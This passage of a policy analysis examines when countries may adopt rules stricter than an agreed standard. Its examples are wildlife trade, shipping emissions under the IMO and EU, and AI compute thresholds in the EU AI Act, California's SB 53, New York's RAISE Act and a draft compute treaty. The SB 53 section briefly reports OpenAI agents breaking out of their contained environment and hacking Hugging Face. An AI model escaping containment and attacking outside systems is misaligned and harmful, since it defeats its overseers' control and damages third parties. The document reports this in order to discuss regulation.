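The duty to consult has had little visible effect on wildlife policy. The secretariat reported in 1992 that parties often ignored the request to consult, and in 2007 that they followed it inconsistently. Some governments had consulted campaign groups instead of the range states, apparently considering this a reasonable substitute. Nobody has measured how many import bans governments dropped or softened after private conversations, so the request may have had more effect than is documented. But southern African countries have made much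 the same complaint for more than thirty years.

Consultation is more dependable where a country's own law requires it. EU law requires the European Commission to consult the countries of origin before it restricts imports of a species. The US Endangered Species Act requires the government to notify foreign countries, as far as practical, before it lists a species that lives there, and to invite their comments. An agency that skips this step risks losing in its own courts. Under these laws, regulators can get information from the range states before deciding, though the range states have no veto.

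The same is true of justification. When the United Kingdom passed its Ivory Act in 2018, a group of antique dealers argued in court that the ban was disproportionate because there was little evidence that sales of old ivory encouraged poaching. The government had to present its evidence, and explain why a milder law would not be enough, to judges who could have overturned the ban. It won in the High Court in 2019 and on appeal in 2020. The judges accepted that the government could act as a precaution and to set an example to other countries, so having to justify the ban did not weaken it.

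Article 43 has no comparable judge. It also lets governments report after they have acted, when ministers have already defended the closure in public and would find it embarrassing to withdraw it. But if governments had to give advance notice in an epidemic, travellers might rush to cross the border before it closed. This is less of a problem for a rule that takes months to prepare, such as an import ban on wildlife or, in a compute treaty, a lower national threshold.

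A duty to give reasons can be useful even when it does not change the decision. The 23 reports that the WHO had received by 7 February 2020 gave other governments a first look at the evidence behind the closures and let them count the countries that had not reported. But reasons were not enough for South Africa in November 2021, when its exporters and tourist businesses lost money because it had promptly reported a variant. Nothing in Article 43 entitled them to compensation.

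## Shipping emissions: acting alone where the agreed standard can also be a ceiling

Parties to the treaties on waste, ozone, asbestos and wildlife may adopt stricter rules than the treaties require, though they sometimes have to consult others or comply with trade law. Countries don't always have that freedom at sea, because the law of the sea limits how strict some rules for foreign ships can be. This limit matters for climate policy because governments have twice failed to adopt the worldwide carbon price for shipping that they approved in April 2025. The EU already makes ships pay for their emissions, and it avoids the limit by charging only those that call at its ports.

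### How strict a country may be with foreign ships

A container ship can pass a dozen countries on one voyage, and its owner cannot change the hull or crew to suit each one. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea therefore leaves some subjects to common standards, most of which governments negotiate at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency. Under Article 21(2) (United Nations, 1982), a country may not set its own rules on the design, construction, crewing or equipment of ships passing through its territorial sea, the first 12 nautical miles off its coast. Its rules on these subjects may only put generally accepted international standards into effect.

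The United Nations convention's chapter on pollution, *Protection and Preservation of the Marine Environment*, gives a country more or less freedom depending on its connection with the ship.

| The country's position | How strict its pollution rules may be |
|---|---|
| The ship flies its flag | At least as strict as the international rules, with no upper limit |
| The ship wants to enter its port | It may set its own conditions of entry |
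| The ship passes within 12 nautical miles | Stricter on matters such as discharges, but not on design, construction, crewing or equipment |
| The ship passes between 12 and 200 nautical miles | International rules only, unless the IMO approves special measures for a defined area |

The same IMO standard can therefore be a floor for the flag state and a ceiling for a country whose coast the ship passes. A country that wants more protection in the outer zone must first consult the other countries concerned through the IMO and submit scientific evidence that the area needs special treatment. The IMO has 12 months to decide, and the new rules can't apply to foreign ships until 15 months after the application. By contrast, the International Health Regulations allow a government to act before explaining its reasons.

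Ports are different because Article 211(3) presupposes that countries may set their own anti-pollution conditions for entry, and requires them only to publish the conditions and inform the IMO. Baumgartner and Oliver, in *Conditions on Entry of Foreign-Flag Vessels into US Ports*, write that a country may generally restrict entry by any foreign ship unless the country has clearly granted a right to enter. Customary law makes an exception for ships in distress. UNCLOS Debate, a website on whether the United States should join the convention, gives an example of the country using this freedom. Since the 1990s, the United States has required ships to exchange their ballast water far out at sea before they enter the Great Lakes, to keep out invasive species.

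Port conditions can even cover a ship's design. In 1990 the US Congress passed a law that gradually required oil tankers using American ports to have double hulls. No coastal state could have required this of a foreign tanker that was only passing by.

A condition for entering a country's ports resembles a market-access rule, since shipowners who dislike it can trade elsewhere. A country's rule for ships that fly its flag is closer to a production rule, and owners can escape it by registering their ships in another country. The law of the sea lets a country set stricter rules of both kinds. A compute treaty that did the same would let a party lower the threshold for training runs at home and bar models trained above that limit from its market.

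### A stricter local rule that fell to uniformity

In 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and spilled more than 11 million gallons of crude oil. Washington State, which has several refineries on the shores of Puget Sound, responded with its own rules for tankers. Intertanko, a trade association whose members own about 80 per cent of the world's independent tanker fleet, sued the state. Thirteen governments also complained to the US State Department that rules that differed across the country would cause uncertainty and set a bad precedent for other federations.

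Two lower courts upheld nearly all the rules. In the United States Supreme Court's *United States v. Locke* (2000), the judges unanimously struck down four of them:

- a training programme for crews, with weekly, monthly and quarterly drills
- a test of the crew's English
- a minimum of two licensed officers, a helmsman and a lookout on watch
- reports to the state on accidents and near misses anywhere in the world

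The judges relied on pre-emption, the displacement of lower-level law by higher-level law. In 1972 Congress had told the Coast Guard to regulate how companies design, crew and operate tankers, and the Court held that states therefore could not regulate those subjects. An English-language requirement, for example, would restrict whom an operator could hire for a ship that was still thousands of miles from Puget Sound. The judges accepted that all the existing regulation together might be insufficient, but held that Congress and the Coast Guard had to decide whether it was.

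Washington State had relied on a clause much like a stricter-measures clause. The clause, in the federal oil pollution law of 1990, said that nothing in that Act affected the states' authority to impose "additional liability or requirements" concerning oil discharges. The Court read it narrowly for two reasons. The clause was in the part of the Act about liability and compensation, so it protected state laws on who pays for a spill. It also limited only the effect of the 1990 Act and one or two other named laws, so the 1972 statute still displaced the state's rules. Drafters of a compute treaty could avoid both problems by putting the clause next to the article that sets the threshold and listing the related agreements it covers.

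The ruling still lets a state require a tug escort or a local pilot to deal with the peculiarities of its own waters, such as shallow or narrow channels. In the Los Angeles Times' *Court Curbs State Rules on Tankers*, a Californian official said the opinion appeared to allow the state's rules for ships close to the coast. Washington State suspended enforcement of the disputed regulations in June 2000. A lower compute threshold would not fit the exception for local waters, because the danger from a model does not depend on local geography.

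*Locke* concerns a state within a federation, and no court could use it to strike down a sovereign country's law. But it shows how a system of certificates can create a ceiling. The US government told the court that shipping depends on reciprocity. When the flag state certifies that a ship meets international standards, other parties admit it to their ports. If the parties to a compute treaty agreed to accept each other's certificates for AI models in the same way, a stricter party might have to admit a model that met the common threshold but exceeded its own. A stricter-measures clause would then need to state that certificates do not override national limits.

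### How the Net-Zero Framework stalled

The IMO's rules on air pollution from ships are in Annex VI of the International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships. They set efficiency standards but no carbon price. In 2023 the IMO's members agreed to bring shipping's greenhouse gas emissions to net zero by or around 2050, and the Net-Zero Framework was their main plan for getting there.

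The framework would cover ships above 5,000 gross tonnage, a measure of a ship's internal volume. *Net-Zero Framework for International Shipping Postponed for One Year* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, describes two limits on emissions per unit of fuel energy, one stricter than the other, that each ship would have to meet every year. An owner who missed them would buy "remedial units", and the money would go into a fund for cleaner shipping and for developing countries. According to Mongabay (2025), an environmental news site, the IMO expected the fund to collect 11 to 13 billion dollars a year. Researchers at Columbia University calculated that by 2035 the owner of a midsize ship on conventional fuel might pay 1.5 million dollars a year, raising the ship's fuel costs by about a fifth.

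In April 2025 the IMO's environment committee approved the text of the framework by 63 votes to 16, with 24 abstentions. Formal adoption needed two thirds of the votes cast by Annex VI parties, so the same result would have been enough. The United States had already left the meeting and warned of "reciprocal measures". In August four US government departments repeated the threat. On 10 October, days before the committee met to adopt the framework, the United States listed measures it was considering against countries that supported it, including port fees, visa restrictions and sanctions. It called the framework a "European-led neocolonial export of global climate regulations".

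The committee never voted on the framework because Saudi Arabia's proposal to adjourn the meeting for a year passed on 17 October, by 57 votes to 49 with 21 abstentions. Adjournment needed only a simple majority, and 27 delegations from outside Annex VI could take part in that vote. Oil exporters had their own reasons to want a delay, so US threats may not explain the whole result. But support had weakened in the months when the United States was making them.

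The United States also wanted the framework to take effect only if governments explicitly accepted it, whereas an amendment to the annex normally enters into force unless enough parties object. The Rotterdam Convention stalled over asbestos because one party could block a listing. The IMO's rules contain no such veto, but a powerful country could still stop a majority by penalizing countries for voting with it. A compute treaty with majority voting would be open to the same pressure.

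For a while the talks seemed to recover. After a meeting that ended on 1 May 2026, IMO secretary-general Arsenio Dominguez said in *Marine Environment Protection Committee “back on track” towards consensus* (IMO, 2026) that members still had to rebuild trust. They planned to resume the adjourned session on 4 December. Schuler (2026) reported in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* that the framework survived another round in September largely intact, despite efforts by the United States and oil producers to weaken it.

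The December meeting ended on the 4th without adoption, and the adjourned session did not resume. Members instead approved an outline for a new text. According to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026), ships would start with one emissions limit, which would later split into two, but the outline gives neither the date of the split nor the size of the cuts. Owners who missed the limit could invest in clean shipping projects instead of paying into the fund, and the return on that investment might let them profit from missing it. A delegate warned that small island states would be the last to benefit.

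The rules would now take effect in 2029, with the first compliance period starting on 1 January 2030, according to *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026). Dominguez defended the choice not to hold a vote, arguing that forcing a decision at the expense of unity would make it harder to write the guidelines and run the certification that the rules need.

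Negotiators will meet again from 31 March 2027, and the committee will hold a one-day session on 8 April. The Shipping Tribune's *IMO moves towards convergence on new rules to cut ship emissions* reports that the adjourned session could resume on 15 October, and quotes Dominguez's reminder that the outline "is not agreed text". The version approved in 2025 is technically still under consideration, but Schuler (2026), in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again*, thinks it is increasingly unlikely to be adopted in its original form. Tonga fears that the outline only postpones the main disputes to the next session.

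### What the EU and the United Kingdom did alone

Without waiting for the IMO, the EU extended its Emissions Trading System, in which companies buy and surrender an allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide, to large passenger and cargo ships calling at European ports from January 2024. The system covers all emissions in EU ports and on voyages between them, and half of those on voyages to or from the rest of the world. Owners had to surrender allowances for 40 per cent of their covered emissions for 2024 and 70 per cent for 2025, and must do so for all of them from 2026.

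A second law, FuelEU Maritime, has applied since January 2025. It limits the greenhouse gases per unit of energy that a ship uses, counting emissions from producing the fuel as well as burning it. In 2025 the limit was 2 per cent below the 2020 average, and it falls to 80 per cent below that average in 2050. Owners may average their results across several ships, and those who still miss the limit pay a penalty.

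Both laws depend on the freedom to set conditions for entering port. Ships that pass along the European coast without stopping pay nothing, and neither law requires a particular hull or engine. But the charge for half of an international voyage covers emissions far outside European waters, and foreign governments are most likely to contest that part.

Under both laws, if the IMO adopts a global measure, the Commission would also compare it with the EU's own rules and might then propose changes, but neither law guarantees repeal. If the IMO has not adopted a comparable measure by 2028, the carbon-market law requires the Commission to examine whether to charge for more than half the emissions on international voyages.

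The United Kingdom extended its carbon market to ships of at least 5,000 gross tonnage on 1 July 2026. The market covers emissions in port and on voyages between UK ports, so it covers less of a foreign ship's journey than the EU scheme does. The government has proposed adding half the emissions from international voyages from 2028. A ship sailing between Rotterdam and Felixstowe would then fall under both schemes, each covering half the trip's emissions.

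### What it costs, and whether ships go elsewhere

Interferry, which represents ferry companies, puts the cost of the EU's carbon price at about 250 euros per tonne of diesel. According to MarineLink's *Interferry Concerned Over EU Emission Reg Delays* (2026), it estimates the cost for European ferries that carry vehicles at about 1 billion euros a year. The per-tonne figure is plausible. It implies an allowance price just under 80 euros, since burning a tonne of marine diesel releases about 3.2 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The annual total is harder to check, and Interferry published it while lobbying for the EU to charge road transport as well.

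Interferry complains that lorries compete with ferries on many routes but do not yet pay a carbon price, and it believes this is already moving some traffic from ferries to roads. The EU has postponed its carbon price for road fuel from 2027 to 2028, and some member states want a further delay. If Interferry is right, the EU's shipping rule is causing leakage inside Europe, and a foreign government could do nothing about it.

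Small firms also struggle with the paperwork. Ship & Bunker's *Don't Expect Agreement on IMO NZF to Spell End of EU ETS* (2026) reports that speakers at an industry conference in November 2026 described the EU scheme as already very complex for an owner with six to ten ships. The cost to consumers looks small. One speaker reckoned that shipping a pair of trainers costs about seven cents and that the IMO's framework would add one more cent.

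Ships on long voyages could also pay less by adding a stop near Europe. Under the basic rule, a container ship sailing from Shanghai to Rotterdam pays for half its emissions. If it stopped in Morocco on the way, only the short leg from there to Rotterdam would count. The EU therefore ignores stops by container ships at certain nearby ports that mostly transfer containers between ships. The first list of these ports named Tanger Med in Morocco and East Port Said in Egypt.

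The Commission also monitors traffic for signs that ships are avoiding EU ports. Its first report, in 2025, found no clear evidence that they were doing so because of the carbon price. That is only mildly reassuring, because owners were paying for just 40 per cent of their emissions in the first year and attacks in the Red Sea had already diverted many ships. Data from 2026 onwards will allow a fairer test.

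### Whether regional rules help or harden the deadlock

Campaigners want more countries to follow the EU. *‘Groundhog day’ climate talks leave shipping industry adrift*, published by the Brussels group Transport & Environment on the day the December meeting ended, called for a coalition of willing countries to go ahead with or without agreement in London. The history of oil tanker rules offers some support for this approach. The IMO made double hulls mandatory for new tankers in 1992, two years after the American law. In October 2003, after the tanker *Prestige* sank off Spain, the EU barred single-hull tankers carrying heavy oil from its ports, and the IMO adopted a similar ban that December. But large spills had alarmed governments everywhere, so port rules were probably not the only reason the IMO acted.

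Regional rules give shipowners a reason to want a global rule. Before the December meeting, 107 shipping organisations urged governments to agree on a workable framework, and the industry has repeatedly warned of a patchwork of national and regional measures. But shipowners have no vote at the IMO. The governments that blocked the framework include large oil exporters, which lose little when a shipowner pays a charge in Rotterdam. They won the adjournment 21 months after the EU's carbon price took effect, so the price had not put enough pressure on them.

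Others, speaking at the November conference, expected the patchwork of regional rules to remain even if the IMO reached a deal. Peter Keller, chairman of SEA-LNG, a group that promotes liquefied natural gas as a ship fuel, asked what government would give up tax revenue. Money from the EU's carbon market goes largely to member states, and the speakers thought it would be very hard to take back. Interferry wants the EU to spend the proceeds on clean ships and fuels, which would give part of the industry a financial interest in keeping the charge too.

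That prospect could make a global deal harder to reach. Ship & Bunker's *ICS Expresses Disappointment Over Lack of Deal on Net-Zero Framework* (2026) reports that the International Chamber of Shipping, which represents shipowners, insists that an IMO measure must replace unilateral carbon prices so that nobody pays twice for the same emissions. A government has less to gain from supporting the framework if its ships will still have to pay in Europe. The EU could solve much of this problem by deducting IMO payments from its own charge, but so far its laws commit it only to a review.

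A lower compute threshold would be easier to withdraw in one respect, because a ban on large training runs brings the government no revenue. If a country sold permits for such runs instead, its finance ministry would have the same interest in keeping the permits.

### Threats against countries that move first

The EU had tried something similar with airlines. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 had left emissions from international flights to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, which had not agreed on a binding measure more than a decade later. The EU therefore extended its carbon market in January 2012 to cover the full length of every flight to or from a European airport. An airline flying from San Francisco to London had to surrender allowances for emissions over Canada and the Atlantic.

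American airlines had challenged the law before it took effect, but the EU's Court of Justice ruled against them in December 2011. It held that the EU was not regulating foreign airspace, because the obligation arose only when an airline chose to use a European airport. The argument for port conditions is similar.

Foreign opposition continued after the court upheld the scheme. China forbade its airlines to take part, and Airbus complained that the Chinese government was holding up orders for its aircraft. In February 2012 more than twenty governments, including China, India, Russia and the United States, met in Moscow and drew up a list of possible countermeasures. The US Congress then passed a law that allowed the transport secretary to bar American airlines from complying. In November 2012 the Commission proposed to suspend the charge for flights between Europe and the rest of the world.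 It presented this as a one-year pause to let ICAO negotiate, and the EU has since extended it several times. Flights within Europe remained in the scheme.

ICAO adopted a global measure in 2016, which supporters of the EU's law can fairly count as a partial success. But the measure only requires airlines to offset emissions above a baseline, mostly by paying for reductions elsewhere, and does not cap what they emit. The EU gave up much of the already wide reach of its strict rule in exchange for a weaker rule that covered more, and kept the strict one only where its own members were affected.

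The EU's shipping charge has lasted longer, perhaps partly because it covers only half of an international voyage and the EU phased it in. Foreign governments also have fewer obvious targets. Many ships fly the flag of a country with no other link to their owners, whereas a dispute over flights immediately involves national airlines, landing rights and aircraft orders. In 2025 the United States directed its published threats at countries that supported the global framework, so a government could face retaliation for voting for a common rule as well as for acting alone.

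A stricter-measures clause would not have protected any of these governments. A party can use the clause to defend itself against a claim that it broke the treaty, but other countries can impose tariffs, limit visas or withhold aircraft orders without making that claim. In a compute treaty, the countries best placed to block a lower threshold would also have the most economic power to punish a government that adopted it alone. That government would probably be safer with a production rule, which places little burden on foreign developers, than with a market-access rule that keeps their models out.

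## AI rules in force: who may be stricter than whom in Europe and the United States

No AI law in force bans training above a compute threshold, but several use one to trigger duties. EU member states generally may not set a lower threshold of their own, while American states may for now, because Congress has passed no law to stop them. Governments have also signed a treaty on AI that lets parties adopt stricter measures but contains no compute threshold.

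### A treaty with a clause and no number

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in May 2024. Parties must ensure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Under Article 22, nothing in the convention limits a party's freedom to "grant a wider measure of protection". The article has neither of the conditions in the Basel Convention's clause, and a stricter party does not have to notify anyone.

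Article 22 matters less than it might because the convention's obligations are so general. Parties must assess and reduce the risks of AI systems and consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban, but each party decides that for itself. The convention doesn't mention training compute. It also excludes activities that protect national security, as well as research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with people's rights. Most training runs would fall under the research and development exclusion. A country that capped them would be using the ordinary freedom described in the *Lotus* case and would hardly need Article 22.

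The convention opened for signature in September 2024, and the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States signed on the first day. It enters into force after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members, but it had none a year after opening for signature.

Article 22 is even less useful to EU countries, because another article requires them to apply EU rules in their dealings with one another. France, for example, could not cite the convention to escape a limit in EU law on how strict its rules may be.

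### The European threshold and who can move it

A developer doesn't need permission to train a general-purpose model above the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, but must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing it. The developer must also try to make the model misbehave as part of testing, reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. It may argue that its model is harmless despite its size, and the Commission may impose the same duties on a smaller model it considers equally capable. From August 2026, the Act lets the Commission fine developers and, in serious cases, make them withdraw a model from the market.

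The AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, for example because of better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The Commission does this itself by a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. The change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of the EU, where the member governments vote, objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. An objection needs a majority of all members of the Parliament or a qualified majority of governments, so no single government has a veto. The draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues has the opposite default for urgent cuts to its threshold, which lapse unless the Executive Council approves them.

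The threshold was still 10²⁵ when Ansari described it in 2026. The Commission has focused on explaining how to count compute. Its July 2025 guidelines include the compute a developer uses to generate artificial training data. They also treat a company that modifies someone else's model as a developer if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. These rules make it harder to stay under the threshold by splitting up a project.

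### Why a member state generally can't go lower

The EU adopted the AI Act mainly to create a single market for AI. Its first recital says that it prevents member states from "imposing restrictions on the development, marketing and use of AI systems, unless explicitly authorised". The Act authorises stricter national law in a few places. For instance, member states may give workers more protection when employers use AI, and may set tighter limits on police use of remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition. The Act has no such clause for the compute threshold, and only the Commission may enforce the rules on general-purpose models, so member states can neither lower nor raise the threshold of 10²⁵.

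The EU's treaties usually let member states adopt stricter measures than EU environmental laws require, as long as they notify the Commission and comply with the rest of EU law. For single-market laws like the AI Act, the treaties allow only a narrow exception. A government that wants a new, stricter rule must have new scientific evidence about the environment or the working environment, show that the problem is specific to its country, and get the Commission's approval. A government worried that a model might help someone make a pathogen would fail nearly all of these tests, since that danger is much the same across the EU.

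Italy tested how much room the EU AI Act leaves for national rules when it passed its own AI law in September 2025. The Commission had objected to a draft, and the law as passed states that it creates no obligations for AI systems or general-purpose models beyond those in the Act.

A member state might still find a way to limit training itself. The Act doesn't apply to research and development before a model reaches the market, and it leaves national security to the member states. A government could argue that a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP falls under one of these exceptions. The Commission would probably reply that the recital mentions development, and that a national ban would fragment the market the Act was meant to unify. No court has ruled on this. The national security argument seems stronger, but it would be awkward for a government to make if it let its companies buy access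 to models trained abroad above that limit.

### What this means for a treaty that the EU joins

If the EU joined a compute treaty with a stricter-measures clause, the EU as a whole would probably have to adopt any stricter rules. Under EU law, only the EU may conclude an international agreement that could affect its common rules. The EU signed the Council of Europe convention on that basis and plans to carry it out through the AI Act. Member states might insist on joining a compute treaty as well, because it matters for national security. Most of them are parties to the Basel, Montreal and Rotterdam treaties alongside the EU. But joining separately would not leave them free to adopt whatever stricter rules they wanted.

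In 2005 Sweden proposed adding PFOS, a chemical in firefighting foam and stain repellents, to the Stockholm Convention's list of pollutants to eliminate, while the EU had decided to put forward other substances first. The Commission sued, and in 2010 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Sweden had broken its duty of cooperation, because the proposal divided the EU's position and could have led to a rule that bound the whole EU. Any member state that proposed a lower compute threshold on its own would risk a similar ruling.

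The EU would also need a new law to turn a lower limit into a ban, because the Commission can change the compute threshold that triggers the AI Act's duties but cannot turn those duties into a prohibition. The Commission would have to propose the law, and the Parliament and at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population, would have to approve it. The AI Act took more than three years from proposal to adoption.

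Some member states moved ahead of the rest on CFCs in 1990. A similar group could not easily do so for compute, so a few worried governments lack one of the ways such governments have begun to push a larger bloc toward stricter rules. If the EU did act, though, 27 countries would tighten their rules at once, and foreign developers would find them much harder to ignore than a single country.

### The American thresholds

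California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has applied since January 2026 to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. According to the National Law Review, a developer must publish a report on each such model when it releases it, and developers with annual revenues above 500 million dollars have the most demanding duties. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Violations can cost up to a million dollars each, according to the law firm Steptoe's briefing *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*.

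California's compute threshold is harder to change than the EU's. An earlier version of the bill let the state's attorney general adjust by regulation which developers it covered, but the legislature removed this power, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The Department of Technology now reviews the definitions every year, with its first report due by 1 January 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will apply to them and whether outsiders can verify this. It must also align its recommendations with any federal definition, as far as that is consistent with the law's purposes. A higher federal threshold could therefore lead California to raise its own, even if Congress did not override state law.

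New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to California's law. The act uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ and takes effect in January 2027. New York is stricter in some respects. For example, developers must report a serious safety incident within 72 hours, while California normally allows 15 days. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has since enacted a similar law.

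| Rule | Compute threshold | Who can change it | Who may set a lower one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | None | All parties together, by amendment | Any party |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | The Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | No member state, with narrow exceptions |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | The state legislature | Other states, but not Californian cities or counties |
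| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | The state legislature | Other states |

### A threshold above most new models

President Joe Biden introduced the 10²⁶ threshold into American policy in October 2023, when he ordered developers to report training runs that used more than that many computing operations. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of its new models fall below the threshold. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, reports that many used considerably less, and that Anthropic's count includes reinforcement learning as well as the first stage of training.

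Anthropic therefore seems to have counted compute much as California does. If so, most of its 2026 models were not "frontier models" under SB 53, and the law did not require a report on them at release. Many probably exceeded the EU's threshold, which is ten times lower. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP must meet all the European duties but none of the Californian ones that depend on training compute.

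The statement allows for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov replied in the same discussion that Anthropic's largest models may well have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. He guesses that one of them, Claude Fable 5.0, took about 3 × 10²⁶, and that training methods introduced in 2026 get about three times as much out of each operation. By those estimates, a developer using the new methods could now build an equally capable model with about 10²⁶ FLOP, which is the threshold in California's law.

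These are an outsider's guesses, but they indicate roughly how fast methods are improving. If methods had improved threefold every year since October 2023, a capability that took 10²⁶ FLOP then would take about 4 × 10²⁴ by late 2026, which is also below the European threshold.

A limit based on pretraining loss might stay useful for longer than one based on compute. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on this measure. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own figures in reply and agreed that loss is an excellent research tool, but listed three drawbacks to using it as a limit. One problem visible in the data is that loss does not reliably track capability. Radar Digital's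 *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive Claude models had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model but scored 137, against 149 for o3. Reinforcement learning accounts for much of the difference, and a limit on loss would encourage developers to do more of it.

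California's count at least includes that stage. Anthropic would rather combine tests of what the finished model can do, whether it can evade monitoring and how much AI contributes to building the next model. These tests would track danger more closely than a FLOP count. But developers can't know the results before training, and California requires that they should know early whether the law applies to them, so the tests would not meet that requirement well.

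### California's attempts to go further

SB 53 also did not cover an incident that many people would have expected it to. OpenAI's AI agents broke out of the environment meant to contain them and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting. This threshold is based on the harm done, not on compute. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed his tougher 2024 bill instead. Newsom vetoed that bill partly because it singled out large models, when a small one might be just as dangerous.

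California has been able to respond on its own. In September 2026, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). Two months later, his office announced the next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

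In December, California's attorney general and a senator introduced a bill that comes closer to a compute cap than any of these laws. It would limit the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving developers may devote to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. The state's emergency services office would adjust the caps every quarter, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). If the bill passed, an agency could tighten the limit without going back to the legislature, which SB 53 doesn't allow.

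### The federal attempt to displace state law

No federal statute displaces state AI laws as one displaced Washington State's tanker rules, so the state AI laws remain in force unless a court strikes them down on other grounds. Supporters of pre-emption have tried several times to change this. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December, President Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from them.

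An executive order can start lawsuits, but it cannot repeal a state statute. An agency can displace state rules only with authority that Congress has given it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, has used this argument against every federal attempt at pre-emption since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

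Congress could override state AI laws, and the most detailed attempt came in June 2026. The Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would freeze state laws on AI development for three years. In return, the four leading American developers would undergo audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The draft would also write existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). Unions and consumer groups attacked it, and House Democrats rejected it within hours.

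No such law had ended state regulation by early December. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the Democrats' gains in the November elections, but thinks those gains could lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight.

### One national rule or many

Supporters of a single rule argue that a developer trains one model for the whole country and can't sensibly train fifty. Any state with a large market can then set the terms for people elsewhere, who had no vote on them. The Supreme Court has given states considerable room to pass laws with such effects. In 2023 it upheld a Californian law against selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though farmers in other states raise nearly all the pork that Californians eat. Eight of California's members of Congress intervened against Wiener's 2024 bill, an unusual step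 for a bill in their state legislature. The federal government also has intelligence agencies and national laboratories that no state can match, which matters if the danger is a biological weapon.

State AI laws in the United States seem to conflict less so far than many feared. New York and Illinois have built on California's approach, and New York uses the same compute threshold. A developer that complies in one of these states already does much of what the others require. But each state may now have to revise its law separately as the technology changes, and if only some do, the differences will grow.

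States can also experiment with rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment with Scott Singer as lead writer, argues that California's experience can give federal lawmakers evidence they would otherwise lack. Lawmakers who act too early may entrench a bad rule, but society may go unprotected if they wait. A state law limits the risk of entrenchment, because Congress can learn from it before imposing anything on the whole country.

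The effect of preemption depends largely on what Congress would offer in exchange. The June draft's twice-yearly audits are a heavier duty than publishing a safety plan, so the draft could have made regulation of the largest developers stricter overall. A safety group still told reporters that the draft did too little against the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Anthropic's own draft of a federal law leaked in October, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz judged in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that it would preempt so much state law that it was not clearly better than passing nothing.

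A freeze would also do more harm in AI than in most fields. If training methods keep improving threefold a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls about 27-fold in three years. A state that found its threshold out of date in the first year of a freeze could not update it until the freeze ended, unless Congress changed the law or wrote in an exception.

Congress has written such an exception for cars. The Clean Air Act stops states from setting their own emission standards for new vehicles, but it lets California apply for permission to set stricter ones, which other states may copy, so carmakers face at most two standards. The same arrangement for AI would let one state lower the threshold without making developers meet a different one in every state. However, in June 2025 Congress and President Trump cancelled the permission for three of California's vehicle rules, and California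 sued to restore it.

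## A compute treaty whose threshold cannot be revised

No compute treaty is in force, so drafts are the best guide to what a deadlock would do. The most detailed draft, by Scher and colleagues, would let either the United States or China keep the ban's threshold at 10²⁴ FLOP for as long as it wanted.

### What a worried government could do under the draft

None of the draft's fifteen articles addresses stricter national rules, but three provisions could come up in a dispute about them. Article IV lets developers carry out training runs below 10²² FLOP "without oversight or approval from the CTB", the Coalition Technical Body that would administer the treaty. The same article lets that body authorise runs above 10²⁴ FLOP for purposes it considers safe, such as medical technology. Article VIII encourages research on specific applications of AI. A company whose government had banned its run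 might argue that these provisions give it a right to train. The better reading is that they restrict the technical body, not national governments.

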